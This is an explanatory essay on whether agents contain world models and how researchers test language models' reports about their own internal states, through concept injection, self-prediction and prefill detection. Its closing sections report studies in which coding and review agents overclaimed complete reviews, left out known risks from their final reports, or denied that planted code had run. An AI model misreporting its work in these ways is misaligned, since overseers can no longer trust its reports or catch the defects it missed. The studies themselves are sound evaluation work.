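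The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and can refer to anything from a video generator to a simulator. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly as a set of estimates of *P*, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and does not choose between them at random. It can take on goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, an observer can work out an estimate of every *P* from the agent's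 choices alone, with an error no larger than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. We give the agent a choice between two goals. It can step left and then get *at most* *r* openings in ten pushes, or step right and then get *more than* *r*. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore steps right when *r* is 2 and left when *r* is 3. We can infer from its first steps alone that the door opens about 30% of the time. We can recover the rest of the model with similar bets about other states and actions.

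The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to succeed, but it can do this without estimating how likely success is. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

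*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for agents whose environment can be reset. Their method recovers a model of future observations, much like the states that Littman and Sutton proposed.

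### In the behaviour but not in the head

The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a model from what the agent does. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses such a model, or whether it plans with one.

An agent could consist of a huge table that lists the best action for every history and goal. We could recover the door's 30% from the table by finding where its entries switch from "right" to "left". But no entry contains the number 0.3, and the agent consults only one entry at a time. The agent therefore needs no model of the door, though whoever wrote the table may have needed one.

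Similarly, a neural network's information about the door could be spread across its weights, without any activation ever representing how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its choices depend on its activations. But the observer learns the 30% figure by comparing the agent's answers to several bets, and for any single bet the activations need only determine whether the agent steps left or right.

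*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a forum post explaining a related theorem, is similarly cautious. The theorem covers agents that maximise a reward that depends on the state. With 20 states and five actions, the optimal policy reveals 20 × log₂5 (about 46) bits of information about the environment. The post describes this as "a long way" from showing that the information inside the agent has the structure of a world model.

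The bets are also poor evidence of planning. After its first step, the agent only has to keep going back to the door and pushing, without counting. Cifuentes admits that in the partially observed case, an agent that moves mostly at random can be optimal, because nothing penalises it for taking a long time. Its only "reasoning" comes at the first step. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if speed mattered.

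Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the original theorem doesn't establish this. They prove instead that whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with temperature, an observer can interpret the agent's states as beliefs about its environment that it updates correctly. But the model may be trivial, and it depends on the observer's choices as well as on real patterns in the agent's behaviour. A dynamical theorist can therefore accept the theorem and still say that the agent works like a governor.

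### A reactive policy

The dynamical account seems most natural for an agent that keeps nothing from one step to the next. Such an agent can make many good moves in a row because each move changes what it sees, and what it sees determines the next move. Like the fielder, it can reach a destination without having represented it. The world-model theorem doesn't undermine this account, even for an agent that handles many goals, because the model an observer recovers may not be represented in the agent.

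A better objection is that the agent might work out an entire route within a single step, use it to choose one move, discard it and work it out again at the next step. Such an agent would be reactive but still represent plans. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, so researchers have to examine the agent's internal computations.

### An agent whose plan can be edited

The Sokoban agent is much harder for the dynamical theorist to explain, since researchers can edit its arrows and it then takes the edited route. But the theorist has a good first reply, based on the governor. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows down, and we can explain this without saying that the arms contain a false belief about the engine's speed. Editing a state shows that it affects behavior, as every part of a working machine does.

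The theorist can even claim Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation of the network as a dynamical one. A set of equations could describe how the network's values spread and compete without using the word "route".

The specific effects of the edits need explaining. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, adding one arrow was enough to make the agent clear the box away, whichever pushes that took. The same disturbance does make the network settle into different states on different boards, as the theorist can say, but this doesn't explain why the network so often settles into a state that solves the level. The obvious explanation is that the arrows correspond to possible movements on the board and that the network uses this correspondence.

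Richens and colleagues raise a different worry, that experiments of this kind can be circular. If researchers assume that an agent will adapt sensibly when they alter its internal model, they have already assumed that it has one. This objection would be fair against a study that took the agent's response for granted, but it has less force here because the edits could have failed, and random vectors often did.

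### Results that would decide the matter

It would be useful to find a mistake that comes from a false plan. Researchers could collect levels the agent fails without interference and decode its route before the first bad move. The decoded route might take a box through a square it can't enter, even though the network represents the present board correctly. If researchers correct only that step and the agent then solves the level, the failure came from something false about the future. A stuck governor also makes correctable mistakes, but they concern the present speed. The evidence would be convincing only if researchers could use the decoded error to predict which wrong move the agent makes, several moves ahead and across many levels.

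A dynamical theorist could still describe the correction as a nudge into a better state. Reuse would be harder to explain that way, because a plan has parts, and each part should do the same job in a new combination. To test this, researchers could copy the activations for the second half of a route into another level, where a different first half leads to the same square and the boards match from there on. If the agent joins the two halves and follows them, and also reroutes another box that would have crossed the copied section, then two processes are using the same part for what it represents about the board. If the transplant works only when researchers copy the network's entire state, the theorist's view of the network as one inseparable system becomes more plausible.

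The corridor experiment shows something like this, since an arrow about the player's path changed what the agent did with a box. It doesn't show that longer sections of a route can be moved and recombined. If another experiment did show that, someone who denies that covariation ever amounts to content could still accept the result, but would have to explain the agent's success by the same parts, in the same arrangement, as someone who calls them a plan.

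## How a model's reports about itself can be tested

Researchers have to look inside a Sokoban agent to find out what it plans, but with a language model they can also ask. The answer alone proves very little, since a model can learn to sound introspective from its training text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), which announced Lindsey's experiments, asks whether models can really consider their own thoughts or "just make up plausible-sounding answers".

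People make up answers about themselves too. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. Hardly any of them accepted that position had influenced their choice. In later experiments on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred that face.

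The shoppers were *confabulating* rather than lying, which means they gave a plausible report that wasn't caused by the state it described. Something inside them did make them choose the right-hand pair, but their explanations didn't come from it. A language model could likewise have one plan and describe a different one when asked.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

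*Accuracy* means that the report is true. A model that claims to know a fact it doesn't know fails this.

*Grounding* means that the state causes the report, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model's report that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned it in training and would give it whatever its internal state. The swap is evidence of grounding because it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 name rugby instead of soccer as the sport it had thought of.

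*Internality* rules out reports that a model bases on its own output. Suppose a researcher steers a model so that it keeps bringing up the sea. After a few sentences, it may report that it seems obsessed with the sea, but anyone could infer that from reading the conversation.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. A researcher might ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating activations that make it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. This report is accurate and grounded, and the model didn't infer it from earlier output. But the model could have produced it without first registering any fact about its own state. It could have produced the rugby answer in the same way.

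To meet this criterion, a model needs a state that represents another of its states. Lindsey acknowledges having no direct evidence of such a state, and instead asks the model a question it can't answer from the injected word alone.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread" left a vector for bread.

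Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply, a method called *concept injection*. Adding a bread vector could easily make a model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought".

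A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer that reported noticing a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models (those Anthropic had released to the public) falsely reported a thought in 100 trials.

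The success rate is low, and probably a little inflated by the choice of the best setting. But guessing is unlikely to produce the contrast with the control trials. A model that guessed "yes" one time in five would also raise about 20 false alarms in 100 control trials. Even a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials.

When the model failed, it often reported detecting nothing. Sometimes the concept still appeared in its reply. With "ocean" injected, it reported detecting no thought but added that the ocean was calm. With "amphitheaters" injected in a later layer, it wrote that its mental state felt like its typical amphitheaters, then stopped and wrote that this was odd. Internality excludes this kind of discovery, because the model could have relied on its own strange sentence. At high injection strengths, it wrote about the concept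 instead of its state, or produced garbled text.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, which Lindsey finished before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025.

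### Noticing without naming

Claude's weights are private, so Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and scored whether a model detected an injection separately from whether it identified the concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
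| Noticed an injection, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Named the concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages leave out incoherent replies. This matters most for Qwen's 13.9%, because the share of coherent replies dropped sharply around layer 70. There were also few control trials. A model with a 10% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 30 control trials about 4% of the time.

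When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then produce whatever word comes easily.

Their argument from wrong guesses has a flaw. They told the grading model to be very lenient and accept any related concept, such as "hamburger" for "food", so near misses counted as correct and the remaining wrong guesses were bound to be unrelated to the injected concept. The low naming rates are more striking, though, because they already include the near misses.

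Three other experiments support them better. In the first, the researchers made the model appear to have said the concept word, such as "Bread", earlier in the conversation. At every layer tested in both models, this helped the model name the concept more than it helped it notice the injection. In the second, they stopped steering Qwen when the prompt ended, before it began to reply. Qwen noticed injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the vector was injected in the middle or later layers. In the third, they counted how many words Qwen produced before naming a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

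These results fit a model that first detects something unusual and then has to name it. It produces "apple" quickly, and the right word later if the continued steering is strong enough. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, which they read as saying that people do detect something unusual and then make up what it was.

If Claude works in the same way, Lindsey's 20% figure counts cases in which the model did detect the injection but steering might have produced the word anyway. Requiring the model to report the thought before naming it shows that the model didn't infer the injection from the word, but not that it identified the word by looking inward. No one outside Anthropic can check whether the result carries over to Claude.

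### A tendency to say yes

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to agree with whatever it is asked, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Its "yes" answers did not increase. The vector might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to have detected a thought about bread was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

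Lederman and Mahowald also found little sign of a general bias when they asked 20 plain questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Other controls kept the strange set-up of the original experiment and changed only what the researcher claimed to be doing. In one, they told Qwen that they might give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it could feel hands. With a vector injected at layer 30 at the highest strength, it said yes 29% of the time. At the same setting, it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered no to the cow question.

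So an injected model becomes more likely to accept odd claims in this format. Qwen's detection rates at such settings were higher, between about 30% and 60%, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains. That seems fair, but the headline rate of 53.9% shouldn't be read as the rate of genuine detection.

They had earlier made the stronger claim that Qwen had direct access to its own state. When they showed it a transcript and asked whether someone had injected a thought into *another* model, it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself at many layers, but much less often at some early ones. They first took this gap as evidence of direct access. But "yes" answers dropped just as much when they asked about Qwen itself in prompts as long as the transcript prompts, so the gap came from prompt length. A short prompt about another model brought back a smaller gap, but the result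 depended so much on wording that they no longer put much weight on it.

A better way to deal with the bias is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, the researchers inject a vector while the model processes one of several sentences, and the model has to say which. With five sentences, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time, and a tendency to agree won't improve its score. In the other, they inject a vector into two sentences and ask which injection was stronger. The study covered six models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families. Models with one billion parameters did no better than chance. Those with at least two or three billion did reliably better, and larger models generally did best.

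These tests show that information about an injection can reach a model's answer without relying on a bias towards answering yes. They don't show whether the model represents its own state, since it could instead be picking the sentence that is in some way harder to process.

### The circuit behind the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce the report. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it continues the original work rather than independently checking it. The team mainly studied Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37.

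The researchers found that the model's answer depends on how strongly features in its later layers, which they call *gates*, promote the reply "no". The gates are most active when no concept has been injected. Injecting a concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, called *evidence carriers*, which suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model says that it detects something.

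To test this, the researchers kept the injection in place but set the top gates back to the values they have without an injection. The model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then reported detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time. By contrast, removing the features that most directly promote "yes" made little difference.

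There are probably hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a geological feature for "granite", and others to interjections and changes of tone. Removing any small group of them had little effect on detection. Removing all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity.

Injecting the difference between two concepts' vectors helps to answer the objection that the model is biased towards "yes". Suppose a single direction in the network made it output "yes", and the detectable concepts were just those whose vectors happened to point that way. Then "trees minus bread" and "bread minus trees" would push the network in opposite directions, and at most one of them could produce a "yes". The researchers tried 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 23.3% of them both versions triggered a detection. A single direction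 did account for much of the difference between detectable and undetectable concepts, but not all of it.

The circuit also supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. Gemma detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers and named the concepts best when the injections were made in later layers. Resetting the gates removed most of the detections. But when the researchers started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the same reset only reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%.

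The ability seems to come from training after a model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Among saved versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the first that could tell the difference had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce the ability, and the pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject.

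Some of this training may also hide the ability. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests, and often to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The starting rate was below the usual 20% or so because the injection was weaker. The researchers also trained a single vector, added at all times, on examples of correct answers to the injection question. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts that were not in the examples, without any false alarms. The usual rate may therefore understate what these networks can do, though the trained vector is better evidence of what a model can learn to report than of what it reports unaided.

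It is less clear what the gates represent. Many of them are also active in ordinary text that contains or leads up to a negative answer, so they seem more likely to help produce negative answers than to represent "my activations are normal".

### An obsessive prompt

A model could pass all these tests by reacting to anything unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, a trial was unusual exactly when there was an injection, so the results can't distinguish a model that detects injections from one that detects anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a "gaslight" condition to separate the two. They injected nothing, but started the prompt with a passage telling the model that it was obsessed with, say, sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi.

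When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B produced results similar to Claude's, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. This mistake is not very damaging by itself, because neither answer described an odd prompt, and "injection" may have been the closer of the two.

The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama-3.1-70B now did little better than chance and leaned towards reporting an injection. Qwen3-32B leaned towards reporting nothing. Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found the circuit, also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything in either version.

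Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They could not test Claude. Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word while also reporting a concept injected over it, so they can to some extent keep the two apart. But repeating a sentence doesn't require a model to work out whether an oddity came from the text or from an injection, which the other models failed to do.

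Failing this test also doesn't prove that a model can't monitor its own states, because, as Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A person can be aware of having a tune in their head, for example, and have no idea whether they heard it on the radio that morning. Conversely, a model could pass without monitoring anything, by learning to tell injections from prompts by some telltale mark.

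### What each side can still claim

Lindsey's result has held up in several open models. An injected concept causes some models to report that something is unusual. The report often begins with the first word of the reply, so the model can't have inferred it from its own output. A simple bias towards answering yes doesn't explain the detections. The evidence for accuracy, grounding and internality is fairly good for the claim "something is unusual" but much weaker, at least in the open models, for the claim "I am thinking about bread".

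Critics can still say that no one has shown that the model has a metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be reliable, and the activations would cause them directly, but we wouldn't say that the rule was aware of its own state. This is Ramsey's job description challenge applied to self-reports. The gates and evidence carriers are more complicated than a size limit, but Macar and colleagues' results don't show that they are anything other than a trigger.

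The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about what to call the ability. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and calls the awareness "functional". Singh and colleagues argue that these results don't establish introspection in the strong sense the term suggests, but they don't claim that the models lack it. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call the detection introspection even though it carries little or no content.

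If a feature represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality and not just to large activations. Researchers could test whether it stays inactive when activations are large for ordinary reasons, and whether it responds to injections that don't change the size of the activations. The feature should also affect more than the network's answer to the researcher's question. For example, it might make the network hedge or recheck its work when its processing has gone wrong. No one has reported such an effect for Gemma's gates.

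In 2025, Morris and Plunkett identified another risk, which they call *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. For example, a vector for sadness could make a model say "I feel sad" without first putting it into any state that the sentence describes. Morris and Plunkett think that detecting an injected thought is the strongest existing test against this, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. That is a good reason to take the detection results more seriously than a model's descriptions of its feelings. Opus 4.1 sometimes described its injected thoughts as feeling intense or intrusive, but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

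### Predicting oneself

Other researchers test, without altering a model's activations, whether it can report facts about itself that an outsider couldn't work out from the same information. Philosophers call this *privileged access*.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested a model's predictions about itself against another model's predictions about it. The researchers trained a first model, M1, to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second letter of its reply to a question, without letting it reply first. They then trained another model, M2, on M1's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions about M1. M1 predicted its own answers more accurately than M2 did. When the researchers changed M1's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed to match.

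M1 may have done this by simulating itself. If its reply would be "bread", it can compute "bread" internally and take the second letter, "r". This gives M1 an advantage over M2, which would have to simulate a different network. But as Singh and colleagues point out, it requires only a first-order computation. M1 needs no representation of its own states to get the letter right, just as you can find out how you would answer a question by answering it silently.

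M2 may also predict M1's answers less well simply because it is a different network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that M1 correctly predicts 50% of its own answers, M2 predicts 35% of them, and a near-copy of M1 predicts 49%. Most of M1's advantage over M2 would then come from similarity, since the near-copy does almost as well without any special access to M1. To claim privileged access, researchers need to show that M1 predicts its answers better than the models most similar to it do.

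Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald ran a similar test of models' knowledge of language in 2025. Researchers can directly measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence and compare it with the model's stated judgement of that sentence. Song, Hu and Mahowald found that models' stated judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lederman and Mahowald add that the models in this study were fairly small.

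In a second paper, with Lederman, the same group proposed a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues found that an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) fails this standard. Li's group measured a model's activations on short sentences about everyday behaviour, some describing moral wrongs, and sorted the sentences into two groups by those measurements. They then showed the model examples from each group and asked it to sort new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was well above chance, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

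But a sentence's activations depend on what it says, so the model may have used the fact that one group was mostly about people behaving badly. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words' initial vectors, before any processing by the network, and it matched or beat the model in one version of the task. In the other version, they removed the connection between the groups and the sentences' meaning. The groups still corresponded to a definite direction in the model's activations, so a model that could read its activations should have been able to sort the sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always naming the larger group.

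### Reporting how one chooses

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues addressed this problem by giving a model preferences that no one could guess. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The researchers invented 100 people, each choosing between items such as flats or refrigerators. Each kind of item had five attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. To score an item for a person, the researchers multiplied each attribute's value by that person's weight for it and added the results.

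Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 5,000 example choices in all, without showing them how heavily each attribute was weighted. Then, in a new conversation, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without this training, the models could only guess, and the correlations were close to zero. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for choices that weren't in the examples.

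The weights were random, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations. An outsider could estimate the weights by asking a model to make many choices, as the researchers did, so the model has an advantage only over someone limited to a single conversation.

A correlation of 0.54 is far from perfect. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that the models might not have examined how they choose. While learning to prefer large refrigerators, a model may also have stored the fact that it prefers them, as a person may know they are impatient without observing their own impatience. The weights are also the same in every conversation, so a model could report them correctly and still be unable to say what went on inside it when it made a particular choice.

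## Whether models can report their own earlier states and intentions

A model's past action, or what it was about to say when someone inserted a word into its output, belongs to a single occasion, unlike a lasting preference. A report about it has to draw on something left from that occasion. Reports about actions are the easiest to check because the program that runs an agent can log every command.

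### Reports checked against a log

DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, trained a network to describe what a simulated household robot had done. The network received frames from the robot's camera and a question, such as whether the robot had sliced the apple or washed it, or what it did just before going to the garbage can. The simulator's records supplied the correct answers. In surroundings it had seen in training, the network correctly answered 97.5% of simple yes-or-no questions about actions and 94.8% of simple questions about what came just before. In new surroundings, these figures fell to 89.2% and 86.5%. Long narratives were harder, and in new surroundings only 47.5% of them matched the record exactly, although about 94% of their words were correct.

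The researchers prompted the network for these narratives with "narrate what you did", but it had chosen none of the actions in the footage it worked from. It would have given the same answers about any other robot with the same footage, so its answers require only first-order representations of events.

Language models working as agents choose their actions, and the results enter the text they process. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. The researchers asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review, then compared its final report with a record of what it had opened. The files were few enough for every model to process all of them at once. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared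 in the output of any tool the agent used. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

The table shows results for five of the models and for all 12 together. The last three columns give a percentage breakdown of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs that covered every file (%) | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
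| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 18 | 9 | 74 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 20 | 28 | 53 |

The researchers had planted defects in some of the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had actually done so.

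Each agent could have checked what it had done, because the contents of every file it had opened were in its context, so its overclaiming doesn't show that it couldn't remember. An agent that delegates part of the work might honestly repeat another agent's false claim, but this can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5, which seems to delegate only when asked. More likely, the agent either wrote a typical end-of-review report without consulting the record, or registered that it hadn't opened every file and claimed the review was complete anyway. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. One way to find out would be to ask each agent, after it delivered its report, to list the files it hadn't opened. A correct list would show that the information was available and the agent hadn't used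 it in the report.

In another experiment, coding agents wrote down information that their final reports often left out. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file has the same name as a software module that a program needs, so that running the program also runs the planted code. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, and recognised the trick in 28. Only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the problem. Some of those 13 denied that the planted code had run, but independent logs showed that it had. Such a denial could be an honest mistake, since code can run without leaving any sign in the output that the agent sees. Ignorance is a less likely explanation when an agent leaves out a risk that it has already described.

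Agents also misreport their work outside tests. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and others of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent and its developer were at odds. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) adds the agent's written plan to the comparison, and describes the plan, the log and the final report using the same six types of action. Including the plan is useful because a false report may repeat it. For example, an agent that planned to read 12 files but stopped after eight might still report 12.

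### Detecting a change to an earlier state

To check a model's report about an earlier internal state, researchers have to know what the state was. A log of actions doesn't help with this, but researchers can know the state if they caused it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. While the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, they steered it with a vector for one of nine concepts, such as cats, death or programming. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

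| | Question alone | With an explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" after an injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Probability of "yes" without an injection | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Information about which concept it was | 0.61 bits | 1.05 bits |

The document explained how a transformer's cache carries information forward from earlier text, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. If half the trials include an injection, a "yes" from a model given this document is right 98% of the time, since 0.399 ÷ (0.399 + 0.008) = 0.98. Without the document, the model hardly ever says "yes", and is right only 60% of the time when it does.

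The effect must have come through the cache, and it seems to depend on what is injected. Across 16 versions of the prompt, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same size raised it by 0.24. The injections had almost no effect on plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model finds confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure.

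To test whether the model could also identify the injected concept, the researchers gave it a numbered list and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between trials so that a bias toward saying "cats" would not produce the right digit. With nine equally likely concepts, there are log₂9, or about 3.17, bits to recover. Recovering 1.05 bits is roughly like narrowing nine candidates to four. The best combination of prompt and document gave 1.66 bits, or about three candidates.

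Performance varied widely across concepts. With the explanatory document, the probability of the correct answer was 99.7% for "programming" but 0.2% for "bread". Part of the success with "programming" came from a general bias towards that answer, which received 43% of the probability across all nine concepts. The researchers took these readings from layer 62 of 64 with the logit lens, because the signal weakens in the last layers. The figures in bits therefore measure the information available in the network shortly before its output, which is more than it would have reported.

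The explanation may matter for a different reason than one might expect. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injections, the model was right 68% of the time with no document and 84% of the time with a page of meaningless Latin. (These scores average its accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model said "yes" on 97% of the trials without an injection. The document seems to have led the first model to report injections it could already detect, but led Llama to report them even when there were none.

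Lederman and Mahowald object that being able to read off the concept shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They claim that later processing uses the lingering representation to answer, not that the model represents its earlier state as its own.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model represents the injection as *past*. The model could answer "yes" because a trace of the injection still affects the network, even if the trace doesn't indicate when it arose. Asking which of several earlier messages contained the injection would be more informative. The introspection training study that had models say which of several sentences coincided with an injection comes close to this.

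### Telling one's own words from inserted ones

Users don't inject vectors into a model in ordinary conversations, but they do sometimes put text into its turn. A model that can't tell this prefilled text from text it wrote itself is unlikely to say reliably whether it meant to write a given passage.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell their own earlier text from text inserted by someone else. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and for each model kept the ones it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, either in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of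 its previous text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Its accuracy on inserted and genuine text averaged 55–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With more help, under the most favourable conditions tested, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

In a separate test on 14 models, the researchers replaced some of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at spotting the replaced turns, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. This score means that, given one replaced turn and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about four times out of five.

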